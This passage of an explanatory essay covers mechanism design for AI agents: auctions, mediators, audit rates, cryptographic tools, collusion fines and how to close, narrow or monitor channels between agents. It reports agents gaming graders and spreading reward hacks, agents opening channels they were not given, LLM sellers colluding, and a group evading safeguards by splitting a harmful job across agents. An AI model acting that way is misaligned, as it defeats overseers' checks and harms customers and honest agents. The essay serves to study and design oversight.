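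Publishing every bid would let A see that the second-highest bid was 9, but it would also show B's next seller what B is willing to pay. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows that this conflict is hard to avoid. When the auctioneer communicates with bidders privately under rules that hide the lower losing values, it can sometimes inflate the winner's payment without any bidder noticing, and trying never leaves it worse off.

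Public announcements can help keep an auctioneer honest. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers an auctioneer that sets its reserve price after privately learning its costs. Announcing the reserve publicly makes the best first-price auction credible, although the auctioneer might still make a deal with one bidder before the announcement. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) lets every bidder broadcast messages to all the others, so that the auctioneer can't tell them different things. But bidders could also use this channel to signal to one another, so it is safest to open it only after they have committed to their bids.

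### Private advice from a mediator

A mediator can also help agents that have nothing to report, by telling each one privately what to do. Suppose A and B share a server, and each can run its program slowly or at full speed. If both run at full speed, the server crashes. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B runs slowly | B runs at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs slowly** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
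| **A runs at full speed** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent runs slowly and the other at full speed. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent independently runs slowly with probability 2/3. Each then earns 14/3 (about 4.67) on average, but the server crashes one time in nine.

A mediator could pick one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tell each agent only its own action.

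- If the mediator tells A to run at full speed, A knows that B will run slowly. Obeying earns A 7 and disobeying earns 6.
- If it tells A to run slowly, B is equally likely to do either. Obeying earns A 4 on average and disobeying earns 3.5.

The same is true for B, so both obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

The scheme fails if each agent sees the other's recommendation. When the mediator tells both to run slowly, each knows the other plans to do so and would rather run at full speed and earn 7. So the agents will follow only advice that is already an equilibrium without the mediator, and no fair mixture of those equilibria gives each agent more than 14/3. If only A can see B's recommendation, and B doesn't know this, A's average payoff rises to 5.33 and B's falls to 3.67.

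Robert Aumann introduced this idea, now called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. One of his examples was a larger game that contained these same payoffs (Forges and Ray, 2024, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*). In 1986, Myerson and Françoise Forges extended the idea to games with several stages, in which the mediator can also receive private reports as the game proceeds. *An Approach to Communication Equilibria* (Forges, 1986) describes this as a further extension of ordinary equilibrium to cover communication before and during play.

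People don't always follow such advice. Forges and Ray describe an experiment with a game of chicken in which people followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest to follow and 53% of those that were not.

A mediator can achieve more if agents can commit to following its advice before hearing it. Forges and Ray give an example in which the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If both commit in advance to a random plan, each gets 4 on average, and a player who refuses while the other commits gets at most 2.67. The commitment is essential because players wouldn't want to follow some of the plan's recommendations once they saw them. An AI agent could commit by handing the decision to a program it can't override.

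### How often to check

When a marketplace can check a claim, it doesn't have to check every one. Suppose a lie is worth g to an agent, and the marketplace checks each claim with probability p. An agent that it catches has to give back g and pay a fine F. A liar's average gain is then (1 − p)g − pF, which is negative if

p > g/(g + F).

If a lie is worth 100 and the fine is 400, checking just over 20% of claims is enough. These are the thresholds for other fines:

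| Fine | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|
| 25 | More than 80% |
| 100 | More than 50% |
| 400 | More than 20% |
| 1,900 | More than 5% |

The agent must not be able to predict which claims the marketplace will check. The fine or the rate of checking should also rise with the value of a lie. With a fine of 400, the marketplace would have to check more than 71% of claims to deter a lie worth 1,000.

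Checks can also be wrong. If a check detects a lie only half the time, the marketplace has to check twice as often. If the marketplace checks 25% of claims and wrongly convicts 5% of the honest agents it checks, honest agents pay an average of 5 in fines per claim. Large fines let the marketplace check less often, but they can drive away honest agents that earn little from each claim.

The rule depends on the marketplace being able to collect both the gain and the fine. An AI agent usually owns nothing, and may have passed the 100 it gained to its operator before anyone checks. If the marketplace can then recover only 25, lying is still profitable, even if the marketplace checks every claim. An operator can also escape a fine the same way it can escape a bad reputation, by using a new name.

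The marketplace can solve this by holding a deposit of 500 before it accepts the agent's claim, or by fining an identifiable company that can pay. The operator then has a reason to use an honest agent. A fine may not deter the agent itself if its instructions and training don't lead it to protect its operator's money.

### What technical tools can prove

The best rules are little use if agents ignore them or the mediator cheats. Several tools can help with this, but none can establish that an agent's report of its own value is true:

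| Tool | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Message checker | A message has the right form and follows the protocol | That the sender means it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret input satisfies a stated condition | That the input was honest |
| Secure computation | The agents computed a result from their inputs without revealing them | That the inputs were honest |
| Attested hardware | A particular program is running on a particular chip | That the program is well designed |

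Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose and test a message checker for the Agent2Agent protocol. This program sits between the agents and rejects messages that break the protocol, such as an offer sent out of turn. In auctions, each bidder first sends a short code computed from its bid and a random number, which fixes the bid without revealing it. When the bidder later reveals its bid, the checker checks that it matches the code.

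Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other, so the best deal gave each agent all of the good it preferred. An even split would have achieved 75% of the best possible total. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two small Llama models:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
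| Fixed message format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checker | 78.2% | 82.8% |

These averages cover only negotiations that ended in agreement. Every fixed-format negotiation reached agreement, compared with 90 to 97% of those in free conversation. The checker made little difference to the average result, but results varied less with it, especially for the smaller model. In a second-price auction, the agent with the highest value won all 30 times with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value every time, while Llama 3.1 did so only once. Llama 3.1's other bids still won because the next-highest value was much lower.

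The checker can't distinguish a mistaken bid from an honest one if both have the right form. Albayaydh and Zhao also acknowledge that it would miss manipulative wording that follows the protocol. In their third test, three agents had to divide up tasks and reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts. They never ran this test with the checker.

A zero-knowledge proof can protect A from an invented bid of 9.9. If every bidder publishes a code that fixes its bid before the auctioneer learns any of the bids, the auctioneer can later prove to A that 9 was the second-highest of those bids, without revealing who made it or what C bid.

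The auctioneer could still enter fake bidders. If it committed to fake bids of 9.5, 9.9 and 10.5, it could learn A's bid and then claim that the fake bidder with the 10.5 bid had disappeared. Each bidder should therefore lose a deposit if it fails to reveal its bid. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* describes earlier research showing that cryptography can make an auction credible and incentive compatible with limited communication, if the bidders' values meet certain statistical conditions.

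Secure computation can replace the trusted mediator altogether. Suppose the three bidders want to know only the total of their values. Each splits its value into three random-looking numbers and gives one to each bidder, keeping one for itself. All the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value, 10 | 73 | 58 | 79 |
| B's value, 9 | 21 | 64 | 24 |
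| C's value, 4 | 47 | 05 | 52 |
| Sum that each bidder announces | 41 | 27 | 55 |

The three sums add up to 123, so the total is 23. No bidder has seen enough pieces to work out another's value, but B and C together could still find A's by subtracting their own values from the total. More elaborate versions of this method can find the winner and the second-highest bid, or draw the private recommendations for the game of chicken. The bidders could enter false values, but under second-price rules an agent acting alone has no reason to. A and B could still form a ring beforehand.

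Attested hardware uses a chip that signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Bidders can then confirm that the auctioneer is using the published auction program, and the chip can keep their bids hidden from its owner. An operator could also use attestation to prove that it hasn't replaced a careful model with a cheaper one. Attestation is usually much faster than secure computation, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the chip.

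### Public rules with automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether enforceable rules can discourage agents from colluding. They used a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each decided how much to make of two products. The models couldn't message each other, but they could see past prices and quantities. Agents in such markets can collude by dividing the products between them.

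In one condition there were no rules against this. In another, the prompt prohibited collusion. In the third, the researchers set up a "governance graph", a public document that lists each possible status of a seller and what moves it from one status to another. A program monitored the market for signs of collusion. It could issue a warning, then a fine of 35 to 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Sellers that returned to competing could work their way back to good standing.

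| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Public rules with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe signs of collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe signs | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Each condition had 90 runs, spread across three models and the three ways of pairing them. The enforced rules reduced the average score for all six combinations. The ban in the prompt had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher, which is worse, with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

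Under the researchers' version of the audit rule, a penalty deters collusion if its probability times its size is at least the extra profit from colluding. Suppose collusion raises a seller's profit from 75 to 100 in a round. A fine of 35% of the collusive profit would have to be at least 71% likely to deter it, while a 100% fine would need to be only 25% likely.

The agents did not always obey the rules they read. The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total. The agents also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, which may explain some of the improvement.

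The program looked for collusion partly by measuring how far each seller specialised and how far one seller dominated each product. The researchers scored the results with the same two measures, so agents that learned to stay just below the program's limits would have scored well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed limits. Total profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

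The market also made enforcement easier than it would often be in practice. The program could take fines directly from a seller's profits, and a seller couldn't leave and return under a new name.

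## Should a channel be closed, narrowed or left open and monitored?

Rules and fines affect what agents have reason to say once they can talk, but the system's operator also has to decide whether they can talk at all. Suppose three agents are checking a program for faults. The operator could keep them apart until each has given a verdict, limit which messages they can exchange or when, or let them write freely while someone reads the messages and steps in if something goes wrong.

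### Closing the channel

Suppose each of the three agents misses a given fault 20% of the time. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the second and third agents just repeat the first one's verdict, their reviews add nothing, and all three miss the fault 20% of the time.

Keeping agents apart can't remove mistakes they have in common. If each of three agents misses about 20% of faults, and half of those misses come from a blind spot they all share, as copies of one model might, then all three will miss the same 10% or so of faults even if they never communicate.

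A closed channel also keeps bad practices from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

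When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat afterwards only partly helped. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

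Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

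The choice also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents running small open models could lead stronger closed models to cheat. They also found that cheating could survive when a system combined or chose among several agents' solutions. An operator therefore can't rely on a final selection step to remove cheats, especially if it selects by test score.

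Closing the channel would have blocked warnings as well as cheats. In one of Vaid's team experiments, a chat message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Isolated agents also can't combine what each of them knows, and they may all waste time on the same dead end.

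These costs are smallest when a job splits into independent parts, which is where Anthropic thinks simple groups of agents are already most useful. The agents also have to stay separated, because even one leaked bit can ruin some tests, though others tolerate a limited leak. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describe two incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents set up channels that the company had not given them.

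### Leaving it open and monitoring it

If agents can see each other's work, some may notice cheating and object. This happened in a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, which Clark describes in detail in *Import AI 472*. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in a formal language, and told them not to cheat. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that automatically received every accepted proof.

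In just under an hour, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to get false proofs past the grader. Others learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Only 14% of the agents cheated, including 5 percentage points from agents that hesitated at first. Another 62% never noticed the cheating. The rules gave the hesitant agents a reason to give in. As The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains, each problem closed for good once someone submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on.

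The remaining 24% objected. They inspected the false proofs, warned others privately and on the message board, proposed repairs to the grader, and in at least one case refused to continue. But they couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. They also complained to the organisers through a feedback tool, which nobody read during the run.

Vaid's results suggest another reason the objections failed. When the record showed a cheat without a label, 20% of agents cheated after a warning. When the record labelled the same cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In the DeepMind study, the library contained only accepted proofs, so agents saw evidence that cheating worked alongside every warning.

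The DeepMind researchers conclude that operators should give agents structured channels that people can monitor and audit. They argue that denying agents legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels" (quoted in The Indian Express).

Their case study can't show this, because all 100 agents had legitimate channels. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't provide a comparison with agents that lacked such channels. It also argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. That is true of the agent that found the flaw by itself, but far fewer agents would probably have learned the trick without the library.

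OpenAI's incidents are better evidence, since those agents did communicate when they weren't supposed to. But OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. If so, better training might reduce it without giving every agent a message board. A legitimate channel also wouldn't remove the reason for a hidden one, because agents may still share cheats or fix prices where nobody is reading. Someone could test the researchers' claim by giving a monitored board to half of a set of agents and no board to the rest, then counting the hidden channels in each half.

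For now, the incidents support a weaker conclusion, that an operator who closes a channel still has to watch for new ones.

Monitoring has to be fast enough to catch a problem as it happens. A person who checked the DeepMind library once an hour could have missed the whole episode. The monitor also needs the power to stop a submission, withdraw one that was already accepted and reopen the problem.

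A monitor that reads each agent's messages separately can also miss harm that the agents do together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking tasks for different agents. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family, so that it is less likely to fail in the same way as the agents. He also warns that training agents against a monitor can teach them to hide bad behaviour from it.

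### Narrowing it

An operator can restrict what agents write, who receives it and when, or decide who is responsible for acting on it. Each restriction can remove useful messages along with harmful ones.

**Fixed message types.** Suppose a customer ordered one of two connector types and a warehouse delivered one of them, with each type equally likely in both cases. Agent A knows which type the customer ordered, and agent B knows which type arrived. If they can exchange only their estimates of the chance that the order and delivery match, both will always send "50%", even though naming the connector types would settle the question.

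Chu and Shen (2026) tested a larger version of this problem in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three agents had separate noisy sensor readings from one machine. The message format therefore has to suit the evidence, as Cahyono's experiment with 200-character messages also suggested.

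Letting the receiver ask a question can make a narrow channel more useful. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a table of repair decisions and another had the error code to look up. With a 64-token limit, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the code, and in all 100 when it learned the code first. Writing the table more compactly removed this advantage for small tables. Asking first also didn't help a small Gemma model, which left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

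Required fields can bring out information that agents omit from free conversation. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents often don't report their results, especially failures that would help others rule out a wrong idea. A form with a space for failed attempts might help if agents fill it in honestly.

**Limited recipients.** Suppose each agent that sees a cheat has a one in four chance of copying it. If three new agents see each cheat, a cheat leads to 0.75 more cheats on average, and the cheating dies out after about four cases, counting the first. If six new agents see each cheat, the average rises to 1.5, and the cheating can keep growing. Useful discoveries spread the same way, so a network sparse enough to stop every cheat may also stop good ideas.

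*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier research in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors but still passed on useful information. The right number of links, however, depends on how readily agents copy. In Vaid's networks, six neighbours were enough for cheating to spread on one problem but not on the other.

The operator can delay accepting each piece of work until it passes a second check. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. A delay slows honest agents too, so it makes most sense where others will build on the work.

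An operator can also make agents write something before they read each other's work. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write 1,000 research proposals under each arrangement. Groups that began with separate drafts had the most varied ideas at the start, and groups split into subgroups kept up useful criticism for longer. The arrangements that preserved independence had only modest effects on quality, as judged by a language model.

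Chen and colleagues tested this only on research proposals and mainly with one model. With the reasoning model o1-mini, subgroups seemed to make the ideas less varied. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) also attributes part of the improvement from one of its discussion formats to having agents draft separately. This fits Ann and colleagues' view that agents' work becomes less varied when they read each other's complete solutions.

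**Appointed responsibility.** More communication doesn't guarantee that any agent will act on a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the rest were discharged, the average cost across all 100 would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

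In the ordinary team, a manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message each other. The researchers compared this team with a single agent and with several other arrangements, using five Claude models. These are the gains over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught:

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 |
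| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 |

The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system was also unreliable. The safety lead was a single coder who was assigned to make the finished program safe and allowed to change any file.

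Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the team and the single agent to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in the ordinary team were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. However, a language model identified the behaviours from transcripts after being shown how each program had performed, which may have influenced its labels.

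In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, combining a specification with a lead was again the most reliable arrangement, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in this task. The study covered only Claude models, and it treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target, which may not be the right one.

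Giving one agent authority may also harm creative work. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, groups led by a senior expert produced less varied proposals than groups of junior equals. A safety lead would probably reduce variety less if it tested and corrected the result without directing the discussion.

### Four cases

| | Closed | Narrowed | Open and monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint proof-writing** | Agents repeat each other's work | Agents share statements and checked proofs | Ideas spread faster, and so do ways to fool the checker |
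| **Independent review** | Verdicts stay separate | Agents compare evidence after giving verdicts | An early verdict can sway the others |
| **Purchase negotiation** | No bargaining is possible | Agents exchange binding offers and evidence | Agents can explain unusual needs, but also leak secrets and manipulate each other |
| **Competing sellers** | Sellers can't make explicit agreements | Sellers post prices for customers | Sellers can agree on prices, but may leave a record |

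Agents writing a proof together benefit from a shared channel because a program can check most of what they add. In 2026 Anthropic's agents used a platform called Prove2Me to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took them 11 days. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose researchers helped build Prove2Me, the platform arranges mathematical statements in a tree and links them with proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Anthropic reports that they also checked one another's statements.

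The DeepMind agents used automatic checking too, so a shared library of proofs needs a way to remove mistakes as well. Prove2Me tracks which theorems depend on which others, and a similar record would let an operator withdraw a false result and everything built on it. Agents can then discuss ideas and failed attempts openly, while only the checked tree of theorems counts towards the final proof.

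For independent review, the channel should stay closed until every agent has given its verdict and reasons. The agents can then compare evidence, and the operator can keep the original verdicts to see which agents changed their verdicts and why. If each agent has reviewed only one part of a system, someone also has to test the whole, because the parts can all pass while the system fails.

Agents negotiating a purchase need some way to exchange offers. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement almost as often with offers alone as with free conversation, so a narrow channel is a good default for routine purchases. It could carry binding offers, delivery terms and signed evidence. Free text is more useful when the buyer has to explain an unusual need, and a separate program can handle the price and payment while the agents discuss it. Each principal should be able to read its own agent's messages.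 A marketplace that reads both sides' private instructions could learn their limits and use them to its own advantage.

Competing sellers usually have the weakest case for a private channel. In the DeepMind study, some agents objected to cheating because it broke the rules and deprived honest agents of credit. A seller that gains from a price agreement has less reason to object. Anderson notes that Claude agents formed illegal cartels in a simulated business after being trained, among other things, to resist hostile agents. Someone outside the group therefore has to monitor the sellers and be able to act before customers pay the higher price.

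Closing the private channel won't stop sellers from matching each other's public prices, so someone still has to monitor those prices. Sellers also sometimes have good reasons to communicate, such as warning each other about a dangerous part from a shared supplier. The marketplace could provide a form for reporting safety defects, with no space for prices, sales or future plans, and publish each report to sellers and customers at the same time.
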